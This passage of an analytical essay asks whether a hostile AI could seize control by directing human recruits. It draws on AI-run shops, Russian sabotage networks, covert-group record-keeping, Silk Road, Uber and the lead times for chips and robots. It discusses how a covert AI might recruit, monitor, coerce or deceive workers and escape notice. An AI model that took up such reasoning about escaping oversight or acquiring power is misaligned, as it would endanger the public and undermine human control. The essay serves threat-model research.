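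Most of the shops' failures came afterwards and had a common cause. When the AI made a decision, it no longer had, or did not use, the information it needed, though it had once had it. For example, Luna had made the rota and written the handbook, and Mona had placed the earlier orders and booked the party of 150. Avoiding these failures did not require unusual insight into people, and an average assistant with a diary would have avoided most of them.

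On one reading, this is good news for AI managers, because the shops failed only for lack of office software and a few months of engineering would fix them. Diaries are easy to provide, and a list of past orders that the software had to check before each new one would have prevented many of the glove orders. Project Vend's second phase also shows that ordinary business tools can reverse losses.

Luna found the policy in the handbook when Andon Labs told it to look. A better filing system helps only if the AI opens the right file without a reminder, and that ability is a large part of what people mean by a competent manager. Engineers can add reminders for situations they foresee, but they would not know which reminders to write for a project that nobody has done before.

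The workers did much to keep these shops running. A barista worked around the missing bread so that customers could still buy coffee, and Carson kept the sales floor open by ignoring his manager. Andon Market has stayed in business for months under a supervisor whom one of its employees barely notices. If the removal claim is only that decent workers can keep a simple operation going under a weak manager, these shops are good evidence for it.

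The recruits kept the businesses open but did not make them succeed. The AI still had to work out what people in Cow Hollow want to buy and whether a Stockholm café could survive on ten sales a day, since no barista or clerk had that job. Recruits tend to correct the mistakes they encounter directly, such as those involving an egg or an unattended till, but no one in particular encounters a bad product range or a part missing for next month's work.

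These failures are limited evidence for several reasons. Stronger models are now available, and the next AI manager may remember its own handbook. Andon Labs deliberately kept the setups minimal because it wants to learn how AI agents fail. Many human owners also lose money on gift shops and cafés, and it is harder to make money from a store that visitors treat as a curiosity. During one hour of Carson's shift, two people came in, bought nothing, and left with free pins and stickers. No human manager ran a store in the same premises for comparison, so nobody can say how much of the loss was Luna's fault.

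The conditions were also much easier than those a hostile AI would face. Each shop had a few employees at a single address, doing work they understood. They could joke with customers about the AI's odd purchases, such as the canned tomatoes, and write to Andon Labs when something broke. Recruits in a covert project could not display or discuss such purchases openly, and no company would be there to remind the AI of its own rules if it lost track of them.

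Neither Luna nor Mona tried the obvious remedy of hiring an experienced manager and offering them a share of the profits. That would have been the best test of the removal claim, because both AIs could recruit people but could not run a shop. AI Village's second event came closest, since its organizer knew the work but had only one evening to manage.

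## Human organizers who directed recruits at a distance

Human organizers have directed strangers from a distance in harder conditions than Luna and Mona faced, sometimes in secret and sometimes with millions of people. Most of them already knew how to run an organization, so their record helps separate two problems that occurred together in the AI-run shops, bad management and the difficulty of managing people one cannot see.

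### Russia's hired saboteurs

Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, its intelligence services have paid people across Europe to set fires, damage railways and carry parcels without knowing what was in them. Russia denies this. ICCT's *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026) counts 151 incidents in the four years to February 2026 and covers 172 people who took part. About 95% of them had no formal tie to Russian intelligence. Nearly all acted at least partly for money, and most of those who travelled to another country for the job received only a few hundred euros. Some did not know who the client was.

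Russia turned to such people after losing many of its own officers. European governments had expelled about half of those working under diplomatic cover, according to Cole (2026) in *Russian sabotage & cyber attacks hit all time high*. Figures from the risk firm Dragonfly show that officers carried out 64% of recorded incidents before 2022 and fewer than one in ten since 2024. Yet incidents increased. CSIS's *Russia's Shadow War Against the West*, which uses a separate database, found that attacks nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. A study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), summarized in The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* (2026), found that sabotage rose by 16% in the year to September 2026. On its face this supports the removal claim, because an organization with fewer managers on the spot got more done by hiring amateurs.

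Recruiting amateurs looks like a weaker substitute for organizational competence once one counts the people behind them. Schuurman (2026) studied 145 of these recruits in *Russia's low-level agents* and found hierarchical, compartmentalized networks. More than a third of the recruits took part in several operations, and over a quarter worked in several countries, so somebody had to remember who had done well, find them again and send them to the next place.

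In September 2024, officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, directed two arson attempts on a Lithuanian manufacturer. According to ICCT, two people made the first attempt, and another two travelled from Spain for the second but failed to set the equipment alight. A Colombian in Spain acted as intermediary, and a Cuban went to assess the damage, evidently because the GRU did not want to rely on the arsonists' reports. At least two people therefore did a manager's work for four arsonists, in addition to the GRU officers.

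According to The Moscow Times' *Dismissing Russian Agents as Disposable Misses How Espionage Works* (2026), some of the people the Soviet services recruited disappeared after returning to West Germany, and undercover officers had the job of finding them and getting them back to work. An AI that loses touch with an electrician it has recruited has to recruit someone else to find them.

Nobody can give a reliable success rate for the current campaign, because a fire that destroyed its target may pass for an accident, while a foiled plot usually leaves the police with a suspect. German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts in 2025 and rarely identified anyone. Reported failures include a drone attack on a Ukrainian transport plane at Leipzig/Halle Airport in August 2026, which The Insider called botched. It is also unclear what would count as success. Greene, Soldatov and Borogan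 (2025) point out in *War Without End* that Russia has no codified measure of a successful operation and that even a foiled plot burdens the target. After explosives damaged a Polish railway line in November 2025, Poland deployed 10,000 troops to guard its infrastructure, although nobody had been hurt (Taipei Times, 2025).

That is a large effect for a badly executed job, and it should worry anyone who takes comfort from the incompetence of recruits. But a job done this badly can have such an effect only if the aim is disruption. Setting a fire is a self-contained task that does not depend on a colleague having ordered the right part ten weeks earlier. Stationing ten thousand soldiers beside a railway line burdens Poland without giving Russia a railway.

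Russia seems to have found cheap amateurs unsatisfactory. According to a report by Poland's Internal Security Agency, described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Poland warns Russia is moving from low-cost recruits to professional sabotage cells* (2026), Russian services still relied mainly on people recruited online for a single job in 2023. In 2024 and 2025 they put more effort into organized cells, drew on criminal networks, looked for people with military or police experience, and trained more of them in Russia. Police pressure may explain part of the change. Poland opened 69 espionage investigations in those two years, as many as in the previous 33 years, and arrested 62 people.

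The training and the cells support the relocation claim, because Russia was adding organization that the amateurs lacked. The criminal networks are evidence against it, because a gang already has its own hierarchy and discipline, so paying one is like hiring a contractor. This arrangement also has a contractor's drawbacks. In October 2026 The Insider reported that Turkey had detained 85 gang members in connection with an arson attack on a satellite ground station in Poland, and any of them might talk. Russia also still uses amateurs, and the IISS finds that unskilled recruits remain by far the largest group.

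Recruits who knew the purpose of their work tended to get the harder jobs. ICCT identified 26 people with clear pro-Kremlin views, and all but one knew they were working for Russian intelligence. They often received several thousand euros, arguably because they were willing to carry out more sophisticated attacks. This fits the idea that people contribute more when they know what the work is for. But belief, knowledge, pay and difficulty all went together in these cases, so it is hard to say which mattered.

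Using amateurs also makes it hard to control how much harm is done. RUSI's *How Low-Skill Russian Sabotage Drives High-Stakes Outcomes* warns of unintended escalation through "operational dysfunction". A client who wants a warehouse to burn without killing anyone has to rely on an untrained person's judgment, and a mistake could start a conflict the client was trying to avoid. For an AI that needed to stay below the threshold at which governments react, causing too much harm could be worse than failing to do the job.

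Russia is well funded, has decades of practice and has kept hundreds of strangers busy for years, but the campaign has not achieved its main purpose. The IISS found no significant reduction in military aid to Ukraine, and European defence spending rose by around 12% in both 2024 and 2025. Better management of the recruits might not have helped, because the strategy may be wrong. The same study also concludes that European countermeasures have not deterred Russia, as reported in CP24's *Alleged Russia-directed sabotage in Europe risks mass-casualty event, think tank warns* (2026).

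### Why secret groups keep paperwork

In the late 1990s al-Qaeda's military commander, Abu Hafs al-Masri, wrote to the group's explosives expert about a travel claim. The expert had received 75,000 rupees for a family trip to Egypt, spent 40,000 on reservations and kept the rest. Shapiro and Siegel (2012), in *Moral Hazard, Discipline, and the Management of Terrorist Organizations*, quote the letter to illustrate the puzzle of why covert groups produce so much paperwork when any of it could help the police. In 1986 French police captured a large cache of documents from ETA, the Basque separatist group, and used them in a series of damaging raids. When they caught an ETA leader the following year, he was carrying a chart of the organization.

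Shapiro, in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013), explains this as a trade-off between security and control. Leaders who want their members to spend money honestly and attack only the intended targets have to monitor them, and monitoring leaves records and requires communication. Leaders who avoid both are safer but cannot tell what their members are doing. How much control they need depends partly on how far the members' aims differ from their own, as Marone (2014) explains in a review of the book. Most al-Qaeda members believed in the cause to some extent and still fiddled their expenses. People whom an AI had hired or deceived would not share its cause at all, and for this reason it would need more control over them.

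Shapiro and Siegel collected 90 memoirs by members of covert violent groups from 1880 onwards. Of these, 57 describe serious problems in getting members to do what leaders wanted, 65 describe at least three levels of authority, and 25 mention records or monitoring that put the group at risk. The last figure is probably too low, because few memoirists want to write about record-keeping. But members of short-lived groups write fewer memoirs, so the sample may also exaggerate how organized covert violent groups usually are.

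In 2007, coalition forces near Sinjar, in northern Iraq, captured a set of 109 documents belonging to the Islamic State of Iraq, the successor to al-Qaeda in Iraq. They include signed pledges, inventories, expense forms and staff lists. Anyone who received money had to sign for it, then sign again for how they had spent it. The group asked for more detail over time. A report from late 2006 covers nearly two months and puts spending into broad categories, while one from early 2007 covers fifteen days and lists every payment. The leaders knew that keeping records was risky but still wanted them. The documents are not a random sample, so other branches may have kept fewer records.

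Shapiro and Siegel give three reasons for this behavior. Luck plays a large part in any single operation, so leaders need a long record to tell a careless member from an unlucky one. Suitable members are scarce, so leaders have to discipline people whom an ordinary employer would dismiss. And when leaders die or go to prison, the group loses whatever they have not written down.

In their formal model, the scarcity of members matters most. If a leader could draw on an endless supply of identical people, the best policy would be to use each person until their first failure and never again, which would require hardly any records. With only two people available, one better than the other, the leader may deliberately give some jobs to the worse one, because the threat of losing work makes the better one try harder. That threat works only if both sides remember what has happened before.

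An AI that needs errands done has a nearly endless supply of recruits, with thousands of applicants on a site like RentAHuman, so it could drop anyone who failed and forget about them. But if it needs three people who can maintain a particular kind of cooling plant and won't ask why the plant is in a disused dairy, it is in the same position as the covert group and would have to keep files on them.

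Marone challenges the trade-off with the example of the Provisional IRA. Between 1976 and 1979 the group reorganized into cells and set up a separate northern command, and it became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro replies that the group had introduced "new organizational technology" and that such innovations seem to be rare. Marone reasonably asks what counts as new organizational technology. If changing who reports to whom could relax the trade-off that much, an AI manager might relax it further.

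### Paying for killings that never took place

Ross Ulbricht ran Silk Road, an online drug market, from 2011 until his arrest in 2013. It worked as a business, with thousands of vendors selling about $183 million worth of drugs. Ulbricht did not have to inspect the drugs, because buyers knew whether their parcels had arrived and what was in them, and vendors with bad reviews lost customers.

Ulbricht was much less successful at commissioning murders. A federal court found it more likely than not that he had commissioned at least five to protect the site's anonymity, and he did not challenge that finding on appeal, according to the passages quoted in Techdirt's *Appeals Court Upholds Life Sentences For Silk Road Mastermind* (2017). Prosecutors put his payments at $730,000, but as far as US authorities could establish, nobody died. In one case the supposed killer was an undercover federal agent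 who had staged photographs of the death. In *United States of America v. Ulbricht* (2017), the Second Circuit still counted the orders against him and upheld his life sentence. President Trump pardoned him in January 2025.

Ulbricht had money, patience and some talent for organization, so general incompetence does not explain the result. Neither he nor anyone he trusted could see the work. A person who took the payment and did nothing earned as much as one who did the job, with far less risk, and Ulbricht had little prospect of recovering the money in court. He was like the judge in the earlier pay example who is only guessing, so a bigger payment would not have helped.

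His own market had the same organizer, currency and anonymity, but its customers could check the parcels they received, while the killings had no customer at the other end to check them. The comparison is imperfect because many people are willing to post drugs and very few are willing to kill a stranger, so most of those who offer to kill will be frauds or police officers. But a covert AI would face the same mixture whenever it tried to buy something seriously illegal.

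### Eight million drivers and couriers

The best evidence for the removal claim comes from ride-hailing and delivery apps. Uber had around eight million drivers and couriers in 2024, who made about 11 billion trips, and roughly 31,000 employees of its own. With one supervisor for every ten people at each level, as in the hierarchy described earlier, eight million workers would need about 889,000 supervisors. Uber's staff come to less than a twentieth of that, and most of them are engineers, lawyers, salespeople and the like. (Uber also pays outside firms to answer complaints, so the true number of people involved is higher.)

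Ride-hailing software offers trips to nearby drivers, sets the price, tracks the drivers' phones and collects ratings from passengers. Drivers whose ratings fall too low can lose access to the app. Researchers call this algorithmic management. Most drivers never meet a manager, and the software is much simpler than a modern AI model.

The instruction to a driver can be simple because the task is always to collect a person in one place and take them to another. The driver supplies a car and the ability to drive it, the state has tested that ability, and other people built the roads and the maps. No single instruction like this would work for a server room, because the work has twenty steps, each step needs its own instruction, and several depend on how the previous step turned out.

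Uber's passengers inspect the drivers' work. They are present for the whole trip, care about the result, and are not paid. If Uber paid inspectors to spend five minutes on each of 11 billion trips, it would need about 460,000 of them working full time. Many passengers never leave a rating, but those taken to the wrong place usually complain.

A failed trip also doesn't affect the other trips. If 95% of a platform's trips go well, 95% of its customers are satisfied, and the rest can order another car. The same reliability gets the server room finished only about 36% of the time, because every step has to succeed. A platform would fail too if nobody could get home until all of that day's trips had succeeded.

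Legal contracts also help by making the promise of future work believable. For the worker described earlier, effort costs $50 and raises the chance of success from 0.4 to 0.9. For a single job, a bonus large enough to make the effort worthwhile costs the employer $90 on average. If the worker instead gets a flat wage and keeps getting jobs until the first failure, a wage of $60 is enough, because a diligent worker can expect ten jobs and a careless one fewer than two. But if there is also a 30% chance after each job that the arrangement ends for some other reason, such as an arrest or a client who vanishes, the wage has to rise to about $103. A lawful platform that will still exist next year can therefore get careful work more cheaply than a secret client can.

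Uber started in 2009 but did not make an annual operating profit until 2023. In between, it spent billions of dollars attracting drivers and passengers, and fought regulators in many of its cities. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court ruled that its drivers there were workers with a right to the minimum wage, partly because the company directed them through its software, controlling their fares and using ratings to manage them.

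They had a point, and it also applies to the argument about proxies. The platforms have removed most of the human supervisors, but the software still does the planning, monitoring and error correction that engineers built into it beforehand. This supports the looser version of the relocation claim and counts against the conclusion that eight million people can organize themselves.

The removal claim is correct, however, for tasks that a platform already covers, because the platform's customer needs none of this competence. An AI that wants forty boxes taken across town can order a van, as a person would, without learning how the dispatching works.

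Even there, workers exploit what the software can't detect. In 2019, drivers at Reagan National Airport near Washington switched off their apps at the same moment, several times a night, so that the software would detect a shortage and raise the price. They could coordinate because they were parked next to each other and could talk. An AI that kept its recruits apart would at least avoid this trick.

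### Which tasks suit direction from a distance

The cases differ more in the kind of work than in the quality of the organizer. The table also includes a year of upkeep for the server room for comparison.

| Work | Who can tell whether it went well | What one failure spoils |
|---|---|---|
| A trip or delivery through an app | The customer, at once | That trip |
| A drug parcel on Silk Road | The buyer, within days | That order |
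| An arson for Russian intelligence | News reports, or an inspector sent to look | That operation, and sometimes the recruits' freedom |
| A covert group's campaign | Leaders, through reports and receipts | Often other members, if the police find the records |
| A killing for Silk Road's founder | Only the person paid | The whole payment |
| A year of server-room upkeep | The AI, for faults its sensors detect | Whatever depends on the faulty part |

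Directing recruits from a distance works when the job is short, someone with a reason to care can see the result, and one failure does not cause others. It also helps if the job is legal, because courts can then enforce agreements. But most of Silk Road's illegal parcels arrived, so a good check on the result can make up for the lack of a court.

A large group is not always harder to manage than a small one. Uber manages millions of people fairly smoothly, while Abu Hafs al-Masri had trouble with one man's air tickets. A takeover plan made of a million separate deliveries could be easier to manage than one made of fifty steps in a fixed order. Most things worth having in a takeover, such as a working factory, require steps in a fixed order. Some forms of disruption require only separate tasks, and an AI may not need to be a competent manager to cause them.

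### Cheap attention, many copies and no need for sleep

Unlike any of these organizers, an AI can assign a copy of itself to every recruit, day and night. How much this would help depends on whether the organizers had too little attention to give their recruits.

Russia's intelligence services were probably short of handlers after the expulsions. A handler with thirty recruits in six countries forgets things and takes shortcuts, and Schuurman found that Russian officers were inconsistent about their own security. Using a separate copy of an AI for each recruit might reduce these lapses, although Luna lost its staff handbook while managing only a few employees. But investigators who learned how one copy dealt with a recruit would also learn something about how the other copies operate.

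Managing recruits took covert groups' attention, and the records it required could also expose them. Shapiro and Siegel give several reasons for keeping records. One is the risk that leaders die or go to prison, which mostly disappears for an AI with several copies in different places. Another is the need to distinguish carelessness from bad luck, which remains, but software can hold a long record without paper files. So an AI might well be one of the rare organizational technologies that ease the trade-off between control and secrecy. It would not remove the trade-off, because the recruits have their own copies of every conversation. A recruit whom an AI has coached all day for six months has much more to show the police than one who received a single message.

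Extra attention would not have helped Ulbricht, because he had time to look at the evidence and the evidence was false. Russia dealt with this problem by sending somebody to look, which an AI can do only by recruiting another person whose word it then has to trust. A state also has territory where nobody will arrest its officers and places where it can train people face to face. An AI acting alone would be worse off than the GRU in these respects.

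For more than a decade, the platforms have had software that can supervise workers inexpensively at all hours, and they have used it mainly for jobs whose instructions fit on a phone screen. An AI could extend this approach to jobs that used to need a foreman, because it could coach a courier through bolting down a rack, which older dispatch software cannot do. It could probably also write the dispatch software in a small fraction of the time that Uber's engineers took. Finding people on site who will check the bolts and report honestly would take longer, because nobody at the server room has as good a reason to care about the racks as a passenger has to care about getting home.

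## Hardware production and how fast people can supply it

Getting the servers was the one easy step in the server room example. The AI ordered them and they arrived, because other firms had already mined the metals, made the chips and assembled the machines. That is realistic for one room. But an AI attempting a takeover might want more chips than anyone will sell it, or millions of robots that nobody has built yet, and then it would have to wait for factories. Good management would shorten part of that wait, but the rest would take about as long under any manager.

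### How many people an AI would still need

In a January 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes AI systems as self-sufficient if they could keep going after a plague killed every human. They would have to run their power plants, repair whatever broke, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and make more chips. She points out that AIs would need to be able to do this before killing everyone, since otherwise they would stop running too. A takeover requires less, and she thinks AIs might control the world while people still did key physical tasks. They might then become self-sufficient partly by manipulating or coercing people into building what they lacked.

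In Asterisk, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years and a 10% or 20% chance of never happening, with a median of fifty years. He bases this largely on his reporting about robots. Six years earlier he went to see Starship's delivery robots, which carry lunch around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company is much bigger now, but the robots still aren't everywhere, even though he doubts that the hardware needed any breakthrough. He expects ten to twenty years to pass between the first robot with all the abilities of a person and a hundred million or more that are cheap and easy to repair.

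Lunch delivery may be a poor guide, because its margins are thin and a robot that could do factory work would attract far more money. Cotra also suspects that humanoid robots are limited more by their AI than by their hardware, in which case better AI would make the existing hardware useful. Lee replies that the human hand is extraordinarily good and that robots need upkeep. A prototype might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a person can work for decades.

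Cotra then asks about an easier milestone, in which AI needs only a thousand unskilled people, whom it directs through the head cameras and earpieces. Lee agrees that something like this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything that people do, though he hopes people would not accept it. Such workers would supply hands and eyes but almost no judgment, so *S*, the competence that recruits bring, would be close to zero. The AI would have to know every trade and plan each person's day. An AI that managed people as badly as Luna did would get very little work out of them.

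Lee thinks the number of people would be in the tens of millions. Cotra says she means thousands of people alongside millions of robots, with the people doing odd jobs, as they do in the most automated factories today. Lee still finds this too few because the odd jobs are scattered around the world, and if a machine jams at a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to fix it.

Simple arithmetic supports him. Staffing one post day and night takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working forty hours each. A thousand people could therefore cover only about 240 posts worldwide, and an industry that mines, refines, generates power and makes chips surely has more than 240 places where production can stall. But even 20,000 posts would require only 84,000 people, far fewer than tens of millions. The answer depends mostly on how many places need someone standing by. Nobody seems to have counted them,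 though Cotra would like someone to.

Her own guess is that keeping today's AI running takes tens of millions of people. She cares about the number because a few thousand coerced people or willing defectors might one day be enough. Nobody could secretly recruit tens of millions, but that isn't necessary as long as those people keep working for their present employers.

### Building a chip factory

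A new chip factory, or fab, takes two to three years to build, with "no shortcuts", and another one to two years to reach full output, according to C.C. Wei, chief executive of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips. Wei was answering analysts' questions in 2026 about Terafab, a chip plant Elon Musk plans to build, SemiWiki reported. A fab that an AI started today would therefore reach full output in three to five years.

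The table splits the main delays in making hardware by what a manager could do about them.

| Delay | What more workers or better direction would shorten | What they would hardly shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and building a fab: 20 to 38 months | Permit applications, night shifts, the order of the work | The basic construction |
| Chipmaking machines: often more than a year | Installing and testing them on site | The queue at a handful of makers |
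| Bringing a fab to full output: 1 to 2 years | Finding the causes of faults | The months each wafer spends in production |
| Large power transformers: more than two years in 2025 | Winding and assembly, once workers have the training | Supplies of special steel; drying and testing |
| Robot factory: 6 to 9 months in China, two years or more in the West | Building at several sites at once; converting car plants | Supplies of precision gears |

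Exyte, a company that builds fabs, estimates that going from permits and design to the first wafers takes about 20 months for one very large fab in Taiwan, 34 months for fabs in Europe and 38 in the United States, according to Semiconductor Digest. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* attributes the American delay to permits and to builders who do not work around the clock. Paperwork and extra shifts can reduce such delays, so good management might save up to 18 of the 38 months.

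Older figures suggest that most of the saving would come before groundbreaking. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University studied 635 fabs built between 1990 and 2020. TrendForce reports that the study's average time from groundbreaking to production was 736 days in the United States and 654 in Taiwan, a difference of less than three months. Even Japan, the fastest country listed, took 584 days, or about 19 months. Officials would still have to read permit applications, even if an AI can write one in an afternoon.

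Construction also needs careful checking. A large fab can hold 2,000 machines with an average of 50 pipes, cables and other connections each, or about 100,000 in total. Even if fitters got only one connection in 10,000 wrong, there would be about ten bad ones to find. CSET's *No Permits No Fabs* also describes nearby suppliers as essential, which rules out many of the quiet places where an AI might prefer to build.

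The machines are harder to supply quickly. 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]* reports that chipmaking equipment was still in tight supply in October 2026, and that TSMC expected chips to be scarcer in 2027 than in 2026. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so buyers can't avoid the wait by switching suppliers. TSMC's capacity has historically grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage each year. At 7% a year, it takes about ten years to double.

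More spending does little to increase chip output in the short run. TSMC expects to spend $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026. Early in the year, when the plan was slightly smaller, Wei said that the spending would add little to output in 2026 and only marginally more in 2027, according to TrendForce. In the meantime, the company is trying to get more out of its existing factories. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* describes it converting machines from an older production line to make newer chips. This is probably where an excellent AI manager could increase output soonest, but only if it were managing TSMC itself.

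### Learning to make chips that work

A new fab makes a lot of bad chips. In the simplest model, defects fall on a wafer at random, and the share of chips with no defect is

*e*<sup>−*DA*</sup>,

where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the area of the chip. The research group Epoch AI notes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, recently cut the processor pieces in its best chip from about 665 to about 400 square millimetres, probably to lose fewer of them. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26% of the larger pieces would work and 45% of the smaller ones. If engineers then halved the defects, 51% of the larger pieces would work. The fab's output would nearly double without a single new machine.

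Halving the defects takes time because it requires repeated experiments. Epoch AI assumes that it takes five months to get from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Huawei chip. An engineer who changed an early step and waited for the finished chip each time would get fewer than five attempts in two years. Engineers learn faster by measuring wafers during production and running several experiments at once. An AI could help them learn more from each experiment, but they would still have to wait for the wafers to be processed before measuring the results.

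Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the fabs, because thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra describes two ways AI could acquire this knowledge. Learning by trial and error would be held up by the same slow wafer production, and training on the knowledge directly requires the engineers to cooperate, or at least to let someone record what they do.

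TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that know-how can be transferred to a new place, though not easily. Although the company had its own engineers and had built many fabs before, one executive described "a painful learning curve" before it knew which local builders it could work with, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. An AI that wanted to leave the building to someone else would need the same skill of picking reliable contractors in an unfamiliar place. TSMC did learn. Its second Arizona fab is finished and is getting its machines, and production has been brought forward to the third quarter of 2027, as reported by 张 in *台积电法说会*.

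The people with this knowledge are also concentrated in one place, which makes them easy to find but very hard to replace. TSMC has more than 83,000 employees, and 87% of them work in Taiwan, according to SemiAnalysis.

### A state with labour, money and energy

If recruits and money were enough to produce hardware quickly, China should have no trouble, because it has plenty of builders, engineers and electricity, and a government that can clear land. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which show that villages made way for Huawei's data centres. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the roofs, estimated how much heat these could remove, and worked out how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate what was in the buildings.

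Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the Horinger data centre has about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, with the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100s, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is one of the largest AI data centres in China, but SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times its capacity. The paper projects that Horinger will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028, at a total cost of $13.3 billion.

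More buildings would not close the gap. Cottier and Bye rate Huawei's 910C, the main chip at Horinger, at 0.76 of an H100, so matching Colossus 2 would take about 1.5 million of them. Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. Even if all of those had gone to Horinger, the site would have had only about 60% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Epoch AI attributes China's chip shortage to the difficulty of buying high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor and feeds it data, and advanced lithography machines. US export controls keep the machines out of China, and Chinese firms will probably not be able to make their own until after 2030. As a result, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as it could get at home in 2028, Epoch AI estimates that its output would be only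 about 11% of Nvidia's.

This is strong evidence that a large workforce cannot quickly make up for missing machines and know-how. A covert AI would have fewer workers than China and no government behind it. But much of Huawei's problem is that other governments restrict sales to it. An AI that operated through an ordinary American company could order Nvidia's chips like any other customer, and would face similar restrictions only after somebody noticed what it was doing.

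Even Horinger might be enough. Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level AI needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, and an H100 can do roughly ten times that. On those figures, 81,000 H100s could run about 800,000 copies at full efficiency. An AI that needed only a few hundred thousand workers would have little need for a data centre as large as the world's biggest.

### From 16,000 robots to ten million

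If the world makes 10,000 robots a year and output doubles every year, output will pass 10 million a year after ten years, because ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. If output doubles every three months, this will take two and a half years.

The actual starting point is a little higher, at about 16,000 humanoid robots made in 2025, with output doubling every six months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). Reaching 10 million from there takes 9.3 doublings, or about nine years at one doubling a year, four and a half at the recent pace, and a little over two with a doubling every three months. The recent pace may not last, because it starts from so few robots and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which have been doing useful work in factories for decades, takes about eight years to double.

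Output that doubles every three months grows sixteenfold in a year. Denain and Rivière looked for precedents among sudden wartime expansions, but none of their examples comes close to that rate. American tank production in the Second World War grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold. The fastest case was synthetic rubber, at nearly 4.7-fold a year, and building that industry from almost nothing still took four years.

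The time it takes to build factories is part of the reason. A new robot factory takes at least six to nine months in China, and if output doubles every three months, it grows four- to eightfold in that time. The manufacturer would always have to be building several times its existing capacity before it knew whether the last batch of robots was any good. In the West, where a new factory takes two years, a manufacturer would have to build for 256 times its current output.

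The robots also need precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's fast, weak spin into a slow, strong one. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world's present output would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else bought any, which is only five doublings from 16,000. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, and Denain and Rivière think suppliers could expand output ten- to thirtyfold with enough demand. If demand for robots surged at the end of 2027, they expect production would reach at least 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and they consider 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume ordinary human managers, so a very good AI manager might do better.

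Finding workers would not be the hard part of making humanoid robots. Making ten million a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that building these would take 40,000 people and running them 40,000 to 120,000, most of whom would not need advanced skills. Uber directs at least fifty times that many drivers and couriers.

Production figures also leave out Lee's point about repairs. If each robot lasted a week, making 10 million a year would keep only about 190,000 working at any time. If each lasted five years, the same output would keep 50 million working. Production would have to double about eight times to achieve the same increase, so an AI might gain more by designing a more durable elbow than by opening factories faster.

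### Faster routes

Daniel Kokotajlo expects much faster production. In his interview with Rodriguez, he describes superintelligent AI creating a robot economy within months. It would buy or partner with car factories and convert them to make robots, since cars and robots use similar parts. At first it would pay millions of people, coached over their phones, to work in special economic zones. The robots would then build more factories and more robots. He mentions grass, which doubles every few weeks on sunlight and a little water, as an upper limit on the growth rate.

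Months is a fair estimate for converting the first factories, but it seems much too short for everything else that a robot economy needs, including chips. Denain and Rivière estimate that fully converting an American car plant would take six to ten months, and Ford converted its Louisville plant to electric vehicles in eight to ten. Physics allows things to grow as fast as grass does, but that doesn't prove anyone could design a machine that does so in time to matter. Kokotajlo's research group, the AI Futures Project, now expects that AI could replace all of an AI company's software engineers sooner than it previously forecast. Kokotajlo's own median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. His scenario would therefore start sooner, but factories would take just as long to build.

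His first stage also depends on willing experts. Unskilled workers can follow instructions over the phone, but someone has to sell the AI a car factory, and the firms that make gears and machine tools have to fill its orders. They would probably do so gladly for a well-known company with a good product. If the client wanted to stay secret, Kokotajlo's millions of workers would be a serious problem, because any of them could describe what they were building.

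Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* also begins with people working under AI direction, before robots replace them. It estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold, with a factor of about two from more productive workers, three from better-run organizations, and two from more people doing manual work. These multiply to twelve, so the tenfold figure is rounded. The factors are rough guesses, but the largest is organizational competence. Without that factor, an AI that could coach a worker through a weld but could not run a company would raise output about fourfold instead of twelvefold.

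Perhaps AI could skip the stage of relying on people. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues that any AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote work as varied as mechanical engineering and animation already requires real-time control, spatial reasoning and continual learning. This is convincing when it comes to controlling robots. People fly drones and steer cranes from a distance, and an AI that matched them at everything else could presumably learn to do it too. It would then no longer need willing people to operate its machines, but it would still need them to build and repair robots until it had enough good ones to take over. Like Karnofsky's argument, this one depends on the AI having organizational competence from the start.

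The quickest route is to use existing hardware. In 2025 manufacturers made about 570,000 robotic arms, and the world already has large data centres full of chips. An AI that bought or seized enough of these would not have to wait for a fab. If it bought them, it would need sellers and technicians, who could be unwitting, but it would not need willing experts. Because this route is open now, the long lead times for new hardware are much less reassuring than they look.

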